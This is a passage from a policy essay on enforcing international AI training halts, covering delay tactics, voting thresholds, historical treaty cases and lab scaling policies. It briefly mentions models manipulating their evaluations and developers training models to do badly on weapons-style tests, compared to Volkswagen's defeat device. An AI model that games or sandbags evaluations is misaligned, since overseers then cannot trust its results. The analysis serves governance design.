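Even a well-chosen panel cannot stop a training run if it decides after the run has ended. If a treaty lets training continue until the panel makes a finding, an accused developer can finish its run by delaying that finding, without having to show that its model is harmless.

### Seven ways to hold up a finding

An accused party and its allies have different options at each stage of a case, roughly in this order:

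| Move | Possible use against an AI finding | Similar case |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse access | Keep inspectors out of a data center on security grounds | Syria denied full access to chemical weapons investigators until its government fell in 2024 |
| Dispute the methods | Say that the testers' software exaggerated the model's skill | Russia demanded reform of an earlier inquiry in Syria |
| Ask for more evidence | Call for another month of tests | Russia proposed in 2017 to wait for that inquiry's next report |
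| Keep the item off the agenda | Vote against discussing a test report | The UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 in 2022 not to debate a UN report on Xinjiang |
| Vote it down | Use a veto or gather allies | Russia and China vetoed sanctions on Syria over chemical attacks in February 2017 |
| End the investigators' mandate | Refuse to renew the testing body | Russia ended a panel on North Korea in 2024 |
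| Leave the agreement | Give notice, then resume training | North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 |

The first three can be honest, because a data center may hold military secrets, today's test methods are weak, and more evidence usually leads to better decisions. Suppose three experts decide by majority, each judges a model correctly 80% of the time, and there is an even chance that the model has crossed the trigger. The majority is wrong about 10% of the time. If another month of tests raised each expert's accuracy to 90%, the majority would be wrong about 3% of the time.

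Suppose also that a mistake of either kind does as much harm as 12 more months of training a model that has crossed the threshold. The extra month of tests then prevents the equivalent of 0.9 months of harm and adds half a month on average, because only half of the models have crossed. So the panel should wait. But if a second month raised accuracy only from 90% to 92%, it would prevent about 0.1 months of harm and still add half a month, so the panel should vote. A party that is stalling will ask for the second month too, probably with the same arguments.

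Refusing inspectors access works best when missing evidence counts as a reason not to act under the treaty. Under the MIRI draft, a developer can lose permission for a training run if it doesn't give inspectors enough access to its training data, so refusing delays its own project. Scher and colleagues also suggest that states put large chip clusters where inspectors can reach them from an international airport within 12 hours.

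### Why a few months matter more in AI

The IAEA spent about seven years investigating undeclared nuclear sites in Iran before its board ruled against Iran in 2025, and as far as anyone knows, Iran still had no bomb by then. An AI finding that took a tenth as long, or about eight months, could be useless, because Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone.

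In the leader-follower example, if the leader alone has to halt at 112, the follower catches up before month 5. If the leader delays the finding by six months, from month 3 to month 9, it reaches 136 before it has to stop, and the follower doesn't catch up until month 9.6. The delay doubles the time the leader stays ahead and leaves it with a model 24 points past the trigger. Under a general halt, the follower has the motive to delay instead.

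A delay also matters more as AI research speeds up. If both parties improved twice as fast, as METR estimates Anthropic's models recently began to do, the same six months would leave the leader 48 points past the trigger. And if an order to pause a three-month training run takes four months to issue, it comes too late, because the developer will already have a finished model that it can copy and store.

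### How many votes a finding should need

Suppose a seven-member body votes on findings. Two members always vote for the accused party and two for the accuser. The other three are independent, and each judges correctly 80% of the time, whether or not the model has crossed the trigger.

| Votes needed for a finding | Real crossings that lead to a halt | Harmless models that lead to a halt |
|---|---|---|
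| 6 or 7 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 51% | 1% |
| 4 | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 99% | 49% |
| 1 or 2 | 100% | 100% |

The two shielding members can block every finding if the treaty requires six votes, and the accusers can halt anyone's training if it requires only two. The independent members can change the outcome only if the treaty requires three, four or five votes.

Whether four votes is the best threshold depends on how often parties cross the trigger. If they cross it in 5% of cases, a four-vote rule would produce 45 justified halts and 99 wrongful ones per 1,000 cases, while a five-vote rule would produce 26 justified halts and 8 wrongful ones. But the five-vote rule is easier to sabotage because it needs all three independents. If the accused party wins over one of them, five votes become impossible, while a four-vote rule would still catch 64% of real crossings.

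Accusers can also exploit a four-vote rule by asking for a new vote every month. If the independents' errors were unrelated from one month to the next, a harmless model would have a 48% chance of facing a halt within six votes. In practice the members would probably repeat most of their earlier judgments, so the risk would be lower. A treaty could require accusers to present new evidence before each repeat vote.

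Some proposals would let one party halt the others without a vote. Finke describes schemes in which signatories hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them can stop development by withholding its key. This has the same effect as a rule that one vote is enough to halt training, and under it the two permanent accusers in the example would halt training on the first day. Finke cautiously assumes that no such system exists when an agreement starts.

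If chips needed keys from all seven parties to run, even well-meaning parties could cause wrongful halts. If each wrongly withheld its key in 2% of months, independently of the others, there would be an 82% chance of at least one wrongful halt within a year. Engineers could reduce the risk by designing chips to run on any four of the seven keys, because four parties would then have to withhold theirs to cause a halt. Withholding a key should also stop the withholding party's own chips, because a party has more to gain from abuse if it can stop everyone else's chips while its own keep running.

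### The trouble with unanimity

Requiring everyone to agree to a halt can fail to prevent wrongful halts. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows why, using a model of a jury. When conviction must be unanimous, a juror's vote affects the verdict only if every other juror votes to convict, so a strategic juror will reason as if they all have. That would be strong evidence of guilt, which may outweigh the juror's own doubts.

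The five-vote rule in the example puts the three independents in this position, because a finding needs all their votes. If one has evidence that a model is harmless but the other two honestly vote for a finding, the combined evidence makes a crossing 80% likely, assuming it was 50% likely beforehand. The member with evidence of harmlessness should therefore also vote yes if they consider both kinds of error equally bad.

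If all three members always voted for a finding, whatever their evidence, their votes would carry no information. In equilibrium, a member whose evidence points to a harmless model votes for a finding 29% of the time. The three then catch 63% of real crossings, up from 51% when everyone votes honestly. But they also wrongly halt 8% of harmless models, about ten times as many as under honest voting.

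Adding members makes this worse. If seven independent members had to agree unanimously to halt training, they would wrongly halt about one harmless model in 78,000 if they voted honestly, but 12% of harmless models if they voted strategically. A simple majority of the same seven would wrongly halt 3% and catch 97% of real crossings.

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) replied that real juries can talk to each other and can end in a mistrial. If the three independents shared their evidence before the vote, they would all vote for the side supported by at least two of their three pieces of evidence. They would then catch 90% of crossings and wrongly halt 10% of harmless models under a five-vote rule, the same as under a four-vote rule. But this requires them to trust each other's accounts of the evidence.

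A panel may also be unanimous because somebody controls it. *When Consensus Acquits* argues that an honest court and a captured one look most alike when every judge agrees, and that a little dissent can make a verdict more believable. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a developer's government controls all seven members of a panel. If the panel clears a model by seven votes to none, there is a 17% chance that the model has crossed the trigger, compared with 0.1% if the vote is six to one. A government that controlled the panel and understood this would tell one member to dissent.

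### How Russia ended the inquiry in Syria

In August 2015, the UN Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. Russia and the United States both supported it. By late 2016 the inquiry had blamed Syrian government forces, Russia's allies, for three attacks. Its mandate was due to expire on November 17, 2017, unless the Council renewed it, and any permanent member could veto the renewal.

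The United States asked the Security Council to vote on October 24 on renewing the Joint Investigative Mechanism's mandate, two days before the inquiry was to report on a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun. Russia wanted to adjourn until November 7 so that members could read the report first. Russia lost this motion by 8 votes to 4, with 3 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*. Permanent members cannot veto procedural decisions, so Russia could not force the delay. It then vetoed the renewal, which had 11 votes in favor and 2 against, with 2 abstentions.

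Waiting for the report before deciding whether to extend the inquiry made the investigators' jobs depend on whom they blamed, which Britain's ambassador called politicization. Reading the report first still sounds sensible, and Russia was not the inquiry's only critic. Egypt voted for renewal but also wanted better methods and visits to the sites.

The report came out on October 26 and blamed the Syrian government. According to Sanders-Zakre's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*, Russia vetoed another American proposal on November 16, which again received 11 votes, while Russia's own alternative received four. The next day, Japan proposed a 30-day extension to allow more talks. It received 12 votes, according to a caption in the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution on Investigative Mechanism in Syria* (2017), but Russia vetoed that too. Russia had the report by then,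 so its original reason for waiting no longer applied.

The threat of losing a mandate can do damage even without a veto. Uruguay's representative recalled in the October debate that after a late renewal in 2016, the inquiry took six months to get going again. Many of its experienced staff had left. Specialists in AI testing would find other jobs even more easily.

Countries that wanted investigators to keep identifying the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria moved the work to the OPCW, which implements the chemical weapons treaty and gives no country a veto. On June 27, 2018, its member states voted 82 to 24, with 26 abstentions, to let its staff do this. McLeish's *Chemical weapons* lists China, India, Iran, Russia, South Africa and Syria among those that voted against. Russia argued that only the Security Council had the authority to attribute blame, which would have returned the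 matter to a body where Russia has a veto.

The opponents then went after the money. In October, the OPCW's Executive Council voted 27 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a budget that included the new work. That was not enough, because the council needs two thirds of all 41 members, or 28 votes. Every abstention therefore had the same effect as a vote against. The full membership passed the budget the following month by 99 votes to 27, with 18 abstentions, under a rule that counts only votes for and against. (Russia may not have relied on votes alone. McLeish also reports that Dutch intelligence caught Russian military intelligence officers preparing to hack the OPCW's networks in April 2018.)

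The new team began work in June 2019, 19 months after the old inquiry ended. It produced its first report in April 2020 without access to Syria, and a year later the member states suspended Syria's right to vote in the organization. So refusing access slowed the investigators but didn't stop them. Some cases took far longer. In January 2026, OPCW (2026) concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder at Kafr Zeita on October 1, 2016. The investigators got full access to Syria only after Assad fled, more than eight years after the attack.

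### Vetoing the North Korea panel

In 2009, the Security Council set up a panel of experts to investigate violations of its sanctions on North Korea. The Council renewed the panel unanimously for 14 years. On March 28, 2024, Russia vetoed the next renewal, with 13 members voting in favor and China abstaining. Weeks before the veto, the panel had said it was investigating reports of arms transfers between Moscow and Pyongyang (Bottollier-Depois, 2024, *Russian veto ends monitoring of UN’s N.Korea sanctions*).

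Russia's ambassador said that the panel dealt in trivial matters and biased information, and that the sanctions had lost touch with reality. United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* also reports that Russia wanted the sanctions to expire after a year unless the Council renewed them, which would have given Russia a veto over the sanctions as well as the panel. Supporters of the renewal had already made concessions, such as keeping the panel's midterm report confidential.

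Arms Control Today's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* notes that the panel's mandate to investigate ended on April 30 after Russia's veto, while the sanctions remained legally binding. A halt agreement could similarly still require training to stop at a certain capability level after losing the body that tests whether models have reached it. Russia had supported the panel for years before it had a strong interest in North Korean weapons, so even a testing body that everyone supports at first could later be shut down.

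Eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up their own monitoring team later that year. The team can publish evidence, but Russia and North Korea can dismiss its findings more easily than those of a panel appointed by the Security Council. An AI treaty could avoid this problem by giving its assessors a permanent mandate, so that closing the body would require votes from other parties rather than a single veto of its renewal. But a permanent body would also be harder to close if someone gained control of it.

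### Two findings against Iran

No country has a veto on the IAEA's 35-member board. On September 24, 2005, the board found that Iran had failed to comply with its nuclear safeguards agreement. Twenty-two members voted for the finding, Venezuela voted against it, and 12 abstained (IAEA, *Board of Governors Vote Tally*, 2005).

The IAEA's board was slow to act on Iran. Its 2005 resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, lists seven earlier ones going back to September 2003. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran for much of that period, so some of the delay was deliberate and may have been worthwhile. Even in September 2005, the board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council, as the British foreign secretary explained in *U.K. Foreign Secretary Jack Straw Welcomes IAEA Board Resolution* (Straw, 2005). The board reported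 Iran in February 2006.

The second finding came on June 12, 2025, by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to UN Geneva (2025). The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* explains that the investigation began in 2018 and concerned traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Iran's lack of cooperation was itself a reason for the finding. The same rule would be useful for AI, because a developer gains less by shutting inspectors out if the refusal counts as a violation.

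Both findings depended on how the board counts abstentions. It needs a majority of the votes cast, so 19 to 3 was easily enough. Under the OPCW council's rule, it would have needed 24 of its 35 members, and both findings would have failed. A government that doesn't want to defend Iran in public, or to offend it, can abstain under either rule, but its abstention counts against the finding only under the OPCW's.

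The findings did not bring better access. Israel attacked Iran the day after the vote in June 2025, and the United States bombed its nuclear sites later that month. In November, after another critical resolution, Iran canceled an agreement on how to resume inspections at the bombed sites, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. By June 2026, the agency could no longer draw a conclusion about nuclear material that Iran had previously declared, according to a resolution from that month (IAEA, 2026).

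In September 2026, the board passed a further resolution on referring the case to the Security Council. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that China, Russia and Niger voted against it and that members had been considering the move since June 2025. Fifteen months between a finding and the next step would be a very long time in AI. Iran's ambassador called the resolution a "political tool" and said that inspections were currently impossible anyway. The war probably did more than the votes to end inspections, but a party to an AI treaty could also respond to a finding by expelling inspectors, so assessors should collect the evidence they need before the vote.

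### Judging friends and rivals

Members of an international body often judge a country by their relationship with it. Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten studied the UN's Universal Periodic Review, in which governments comment on each other's human rights records. They found in 2018 that governments were more lenient toward their strategic partners and accepted criticism from them more often than similar criticism from others.

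A country risks little by making a human rights recommendation, and the recipient doesn't have to follow it. A vote to halt an ally's AI program would have much more serious consequences for both countries, so countries would probably be even more lenient toward their allies. An ally's vote for a finding would be unusually convincing, like a judge's vote against their own country, because it would go against the voter's expected bias.

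Deals on unrelated matters can lead members to vote against their friends. India had good relations with Iran but voted against Iran in September 2005, two months after agreeing with the United States to work toward a civil nuclear deal. Critics in India suspected that the government had traded its vote for the deal, which the government denied. In the seven-member example, a country could turn an independent member into a reliable ally by offering something valuable, such as chips or access to leading models.

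### Votes to start an inspection or to stop one

The test-ban and chemical weapons treaties set opposite defaults for inspections. The test-ban treaty would require at least 30 of its council's 51 members to approve an on-site inspection. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council, or 31 of its 41 members, vote within 12 hours to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

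Suppose a third of each council supports the accuser, a third supports the accused, and the rest abstain because they don't want to take sides. The test-ban inspection doesn't happen, because it needs 30 votes and gets only 17. The chemical weapons inspection goes ahead by default, because only about 14 members vote to stop it, which is too few.

Under the test-ban treaty, an accuser needs broad support on the council to start an inspection. Inspectors must send a progress report within 25 days, and they may then continue unless a majority of the council votes to stop them. The accused therefore needs broad support to end an inspection early.

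Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council approves challenge inspections. Scher and colleagues require consensus for the council's proactive decisions, so if approving an inspection counts as proactive, the United States and China could each block an inspection of itself. Both countries can also gather their own intelligence, but this produces suspicion more often than proof.

An inspection does less harm than a wrongful halt, so it should need fewer votes. Suppose the seven-member body requires three votes for an inspection and four for a halt. Suppose also that an inspection raises each independent member's accuracy from 80% to 95%. If errors before and after the inspection are independent, the body would halt 98% of real crossings and only 0.4% of harmless models. But it would inspect 49% of harmless models, which would expose secrets and encourage some of the abusive accusations that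 treaties try to deter. If each inspection took two months, the leader would gain 8 points before the final vote, unless it had to pause in the meantime.

### Leaving before the decision

North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. It suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect, and negotiated a deal with the United States the next year. When that deal collapsed, North Korea announced in January 2003 that it would leave the following day, since it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. Finke notes that many other members don't accept that it ever legally left, but it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

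A notice period gives the other parties time to respond, but it also lets the departing party bargain by threatening to leave. Finke recommends four months, which would be shorter than the notice in most of the 86 agreements in one study. Even so, in the leader-follower example, a leader that ignored the halt for those four months would gain 16 points.

Some governments stop complying with a treaty without formally leaving it. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. It accused the United States of violating the treaty and withdrew from the inspections without having to wait out a notice period.

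The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has a stricter withdrawal rule. A country must give 12 months' notice, and if it is fighting a war when the notice runs out, it stays bound until the war ends. A halt agreement could similarly keep a party bound while assessors are investigating it, with a time limit so that a rival could not trap it with repeated accusations. But no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, and a leading AI power might also refuse to sign an agreement that it could not leave when it most wanted to.

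## Fixed test protocols and automatic consequences

Most ways of delaying or softening a finding depend on a decision that has not yet been made when the test results arrive, such as a vote on the evidence or the choice of a penalty. Pre-commitment means fixing tests, rules or consequences before anyone knows whom they will hurt.

### Why a party may abandon a rule it wanted

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) why a sensible government breaks its promises. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for dams. If people build there anyway, the government's best option is then to protect them with dams. People foresee this, so they build. Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules that are slow to change, and suggested that new rules take effect only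 after a two-year delay.

A halt has the same problem. Suppose two countries are equally likely to be the first to cross the trigger. The country that has to halt loses 10 units, and each country gains 8 units from the reduced danger. Beforehand, each expects to gain 8 and lose 5 on average, so both sign. Once country A's model crosses, A would gain 8 and lose 10 by halting, so it wants to be excused. It will keep its promise only if it would lose more than 2 units by breaking it. Country B can work this out too, so it may not believe the promise from the start.

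### A protocol fixed in advance

A pre-committed test could work like this:

1. Months ahead, the parties agree on the tests, the tools the model may use, the number of runs, the scoring method and the score that sets off a halt.
2. Assessors write the questions in secret and publish a digital fingerprint of each one.
3. The developer registers a fingerprint of its model's parameter file. Only then does a public lottery pick the questions.
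4. Assessors must report the score within 14 days.
5. If the developer refuses access, the treaty treats its model as having crossed the trigger.
6. If the score reaches the agreed level, a halt begins without a new vote.

A digital fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single comma gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the file. A rival could still guess a short test question and check the guess against its fingerprint, so assessors would first add a long random string to each question. After the test, experts from both rivals can look at the questions and recompute the fingerprints. If they match the originals, the assessors did not rewrite the questions after seeing the model. Inspectors can likewise use the model's fingerprint to check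 whether the tested file is the one running in the company's data centers.

Somebody could still leak the questions, but drawing them by lottery limits the harm. A developer that obtained 50 of the 500 questions would expect to see only five of them in a 50-question test.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, would have the consequence begin earlier, before any model has the dangerous ability. Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering. Under Wagman's proposal, Washington and Beijing would agree on a list of warning signs, and when these showed danger approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified development steps would slow or pause. The signs could include:

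- rapid growth in how much AI research AI does by itself
- more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations
- sharp movement toward dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- unusual increases in computing power
- development practices that leave people less able to see what AI systems are doing

Wagman thinks the two governments could agree on this without trusting each other or sharing values, because neither gains from losing control of its systems. Perfect verification is impossible, so the aim would be to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is the better choice.

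Nothing on the list is automatic yet. Negotiators would have to turn words like "unusual" and "sharp" into numbers, which would reopen the disputes over definitions that any trigger causes. Early signs also provide weaker evidence of danger than a finished model does, so they would set off more false alarms. Those false alarms would be easier to accept because a slowdown is less disruptive than a halt.

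*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a pausing scheme for companies. If a developer's model failed a set of dangerous-capability tests, the developer would pause some of its work, and the other companies that had signed up would pause related work once notified.

### The EU's deficit rules

In 1995, Germany's finance minister, Theo Waigel, proposed that countries adopting the euro should pay automatic penalties if their budget deficits exceeded 3% of GDP. The Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 kept the limit but let finance ministers vote on each step toward a fine. By 2003, Germany and France were both over the limit.

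In November 2003, the European Commission asked the ministers to move both countries a step closer to fines. Each country could vote on the other's case but not on its own. The proposals did not get the two-thirds majority they needed, and the ministers suspended the procedure. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the suspension in July 2004 but did not make the ministers adopt the Commission's proposals, and the governments loosened the pact in 2005. As Kydland and Prescott would predict, Germany wanted strict penalties when it expected them to fall on others, but not when it faced them itself.

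After the debt crisis, the EU made the penalties harder to block. Since 2011, a fine that the Commission recommends for a euro country takes effect unless a qualified majority of the governments entitled to vote rejects it within ten days, a rule known as reverse majority voting. If 20 countries vote and a majority is 14, an accused country needs 14 allies to block a fine under this rule, compared with seven when a majority had to approve the fine.

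No country paid a fine for its deficit in the decade that followed. Spain and Portugal came closest after missing their targets in 2015. In July 2016 the ministers agreed that neither had done enough, so the Commission had to recommend a fine. Spain's could have been about €2 billion, but the Commission recommended zero and the ministers accepted. That spring, the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, had said that it treated France leniently for exceeding the limit "because it is France". The reverse majority made it difficult for governments to reject a fine, so the political decision moved to the Commission, which proposes the fines.

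The new rules may still have done some good. In 2011, 24 countries were in the deficit procedure, and by mid-2019 none were, although economic growth and low interest rates must explain much of the drop.

The EU has been tougher on false budget figures than on excessive deficits. In 2015, it fined Spain about €19 million because the region of Valencia had misreported its spending. Fines for misreporting are smaller than fines for excessive deficits, and investigators can establish misreporting from records. Under a halt treaty, it might likewise be easier to punish a false declaration than to enforce a long halt.

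### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

The UN Security Council lifted most of its sanctions on Iran as part of the 2015 nuclear deal, but included a mechanism for restoring them, known as snapback. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to comply. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Because the sanctions would return by default, no permanent member could use its veto to block them.

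Britain, France and Germany gave notice on August 28, 2025, seven weeks before their power to do so expired. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On September 19, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got only four of the nine votes it needed. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four. The sanctions returned on schedule on September 27.

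The mechanism restored the sanctions, but Russia and China called the result invalid and refused to treat the sanctions as binding. They argued that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves and skipped its dispute procedure. The restored measures include an arms embargo, which is of limited use if Russia and China ignore it. An automatic halt on American or Chinese training would depend even more on the cooperation of the party it was meant to stop.

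The United States had tried to use the same mechanism in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. It argued that the Council's resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other 14 members disagreed, and the UN continued to treat the sanctions as lifted. Because nobody could veto the return of sanctions, the dispute was about who had the right to trigger it.

### How Anthropic's commitments changed

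Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was for a time the nearest thing to an automatic consequence at an AI company. The policy defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each required. If Anthropic could not put the next level's safeguards in place before its models reached that level, it would pause. Semafor describes this as a "binary trigger".

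Anthropic removed parts of the mechanism well before it dropped the pause. According to the list of changes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in October 2024 the company stopped relying on tests specified in advance, because its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. It wanted an affirmative case that a model was far from the threshold instead. It also raised the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six. In March 2025, it gave up a commitment to define the tests for each level before it had models at the level below.

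In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pause commitment itself but kept the safeguards already in place. Its main reason was that a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful rivals and lose its influence on safety. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the promise had always been conditional. The second version of the policy set strict safeguards but let Anthropic relax them if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. The new version starts from looser safeguards and tightens them if competitors tighten theirs or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

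The change fits the flood-plain story, in which a promise looks good until keeping it requires a sacrifice. It also fits a simpler explanation, that Anthropic expected other companies or governments to make similar promises and found that they had not. One way to distinguish these explanations is to see whether Anthropic would stop if its rivals did. Anthropic says it would support that, and Fortune (2026) reports that in June the company called for a pause if several well-funded laboratories in several countries agreed to stop "under the same conditions". The offer doesn't require Anthropic to give anything up until such an agreement exists.

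Williams and Freund report another reason for the change. Reaching a threshold could bring a pause or very expensive safeguards, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to think that honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

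### Declaring a threshold met

One of the remaining thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A company can meet it even if no single model is dangerous. Under Anthropic's definition, the company must "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress it would see without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

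Doubling the pace of progress here means making two years of progress in one. If methods and computing power each normally improve threefold in a year, their combined effect grows ninefold in one year and 81-fold in two. A company would therefore need an 81-fold gain in one year to double its pace. Doubling its researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough.

Anthropic reworded this threshold in April 2026 and again on July 8. Under the July wording, the threshold is not met if progress is steady or slowing overall, even if it would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic explained that there might then be no reason to expect further acceleration, and conceded that the threshold had been hard to put into practice. METR later judged it plausible that, a week after the July change, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic published the change with its reasons and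 declared the threshold met four months later, so the timing alone does not show that it changed the wording to avoid meeting the threshold. But a treaty should not let a party redefine its own trigger so close to a test. Kydland and Prescott's delay would help prevent this, even if it were six months rather than two years.

The declaration came on November 10, in a revised version of the document Anthropic had filed for its stock market listing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the versions. The first, from October 26, warned that Anthropic might notice a large acceleration only after it had happened. The second, a week later, said that this had already occurred. The third said that Anthropic had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had observed from current ones. The filing did not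 identify those models or say how much acceleration Anthropic expected.

METR's researchers had come close to the same conclusion from observed data. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers of Anthropic's August report than "less than two". Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying in November that it appeared to have been crossed. Mowshowitz also gives METR's range for the current speed-up as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. With a range that wide, whether an automatic rule set at exactly 2 was triggered would depend heavily on which estimate the assessors used.

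The declaration did not stop any training. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to do several things at this threshold:

- pursue ambitious research on security
- log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for suspicious behavior by people or models
- examine its models' behavior systematically
- become better at breaking its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to try
- report its progress, with a review by at least one outside party

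The policy requires a delay in only two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold, and it is clear that no competitor will soon match it. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. Anthropic decides whether either situation applies. It is unclear whether its declaration means that it has a highly capable model, because the day before it had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold.

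After the declaration, Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further. Amodei presented the steps announced later that month, including the delay in pretraining, as voluntary moves toward the legislation he wants. These steps may matter more than anything the policy requires, but Anthropic chose them after the finding and could choose differently next time.

Anthropic declared the threshold met nine months after it stopped attaching a possible pause to its thresholds. The timing is consistent with harsh consequences discouraging honest declarations, but it could also reflect improvements in Anthropic's models. Either way, a company that has to halt when it declares a threshold met has a strong reason not to declare it. A treaty with an automatic halt therefore needs someone other than the developer to decide whether a threshold has been met.

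Forecasts let a company act before a model becomes dangerous, which benchmark results alone may not allow. In a treaty between rivals, though, each government could claim to expect the other's models to cross the trigger. As with a test, the parties would need to fix a forecast's data, formula and cutoff in advance.

### How other developers can change their rules

Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with similar frameworks. The versions that four of them published in 2025 show different ways of leaving room for a change:

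- OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall danger.
- Google DeepMind describes its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and says that adopting them may depend on whether other developers do.
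- Meta stops development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and it cannot reduce the risk. If a rival released an equally dangerous model first, Meta's would no longer be unique, so its status could change without anyone editing the text.
- xAI names public tests and sets numbers, such as a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK. This is the closest to a fixed protocol, but xAI chose the number, developers can train on a public test, and the number governs release rather than training.

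Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for its policy propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company. Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and justify any material change within 30 days, but it does not stop them from raising a threshold. None of these companies needs a rival's consent to change its rules, whereas parties to a treaty normally would. This makes a treaty a much stronger commitment, but it also makes bad rules harder to fix.

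### Stale tests and known tests

A fixed test can become useless within months. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests of AI research ability had saturated, meaning its models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could no longer distinguish between them. If a treaty required a halt whenever a model scored high on such a test, almost every new model would trigger a halt, whether or not it was dangerous.

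Some questions also take too long to answer by a fixed deadline. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR's study used data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks. In the leader-follower example, the leader gains 10 points in that time. Assessors could meet a two-week deadline for a hacking test, but they would need continuous access to a company's data to measure the pace of research.

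Tests may need revising as often as compute thresholds, and Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal to revise those as often as every couple of months. An expiry date would force the parties to update the tests or lose them, but a party that feared a halt could refuse to approve new tests and let the old ones lapse. If the old tests stayed in force until the parties agreed on new ones, a party that wanted its rival halted could block the update instead. It would be safer to let an independent technical body replace the test questions, while only the parties could change which ability the questions measure and what consequence a result triggers.

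That body would need 1,000 questions a year if assessors tested five developers four times a year, asked 50 questions each time, and retired every question after use.

Companies in other industries have cheated on tests they knew in advance. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognized the official emissions test. The cars ran cleanly during the test but emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. Regulators had published the test's speeds and timing so that every manufacturer would face the same test, but this also made it easy for software to recognize. The EU later added tests on real roads, where conditions vary. Sealed questions would stop an AI developer from training on the exact items, but the developer could still train its model to do badly on anything that looked like a weapons test. Assessors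 could check for this by including some tasks that resemble ordinary work.

### Limiting the harm from a wrongful automatic halt

An automatic rule can also quickly halt the training of harmless models. Suppose 5% of tested models have crossed the trigger, and the test catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 6% of the others. Out of 1,000 models, the rule would halt 45 that had crossed and 57 that had not. If every halt lasted six months, developers of harmless models would lose a combined 342 months of training.

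A short provisional halt would reduce the delay to harmless models. Suppose each halt lasted one month while a second team ran a new test with the same error rates, and continued for another five months only if the model failed that test too. If the errors were independent, all but three or four of the 57 harmless models would pass the second test, and their total delay would fall to about 74 months. But four or five of the 45 dangerous models would also pass and resume training. If the parties feared this more than the delays, they could require a much lower score on the second test before letting training resume.

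Developers also need a way to challenge mistakes. An appeal can be fast if it covers only whether the assessors followed the protocol: whether they tested the right file, whether the fingerprints match, and whether they added up the scores correctly. The halt should stay in force during the appeal so developers have no reason to stall.

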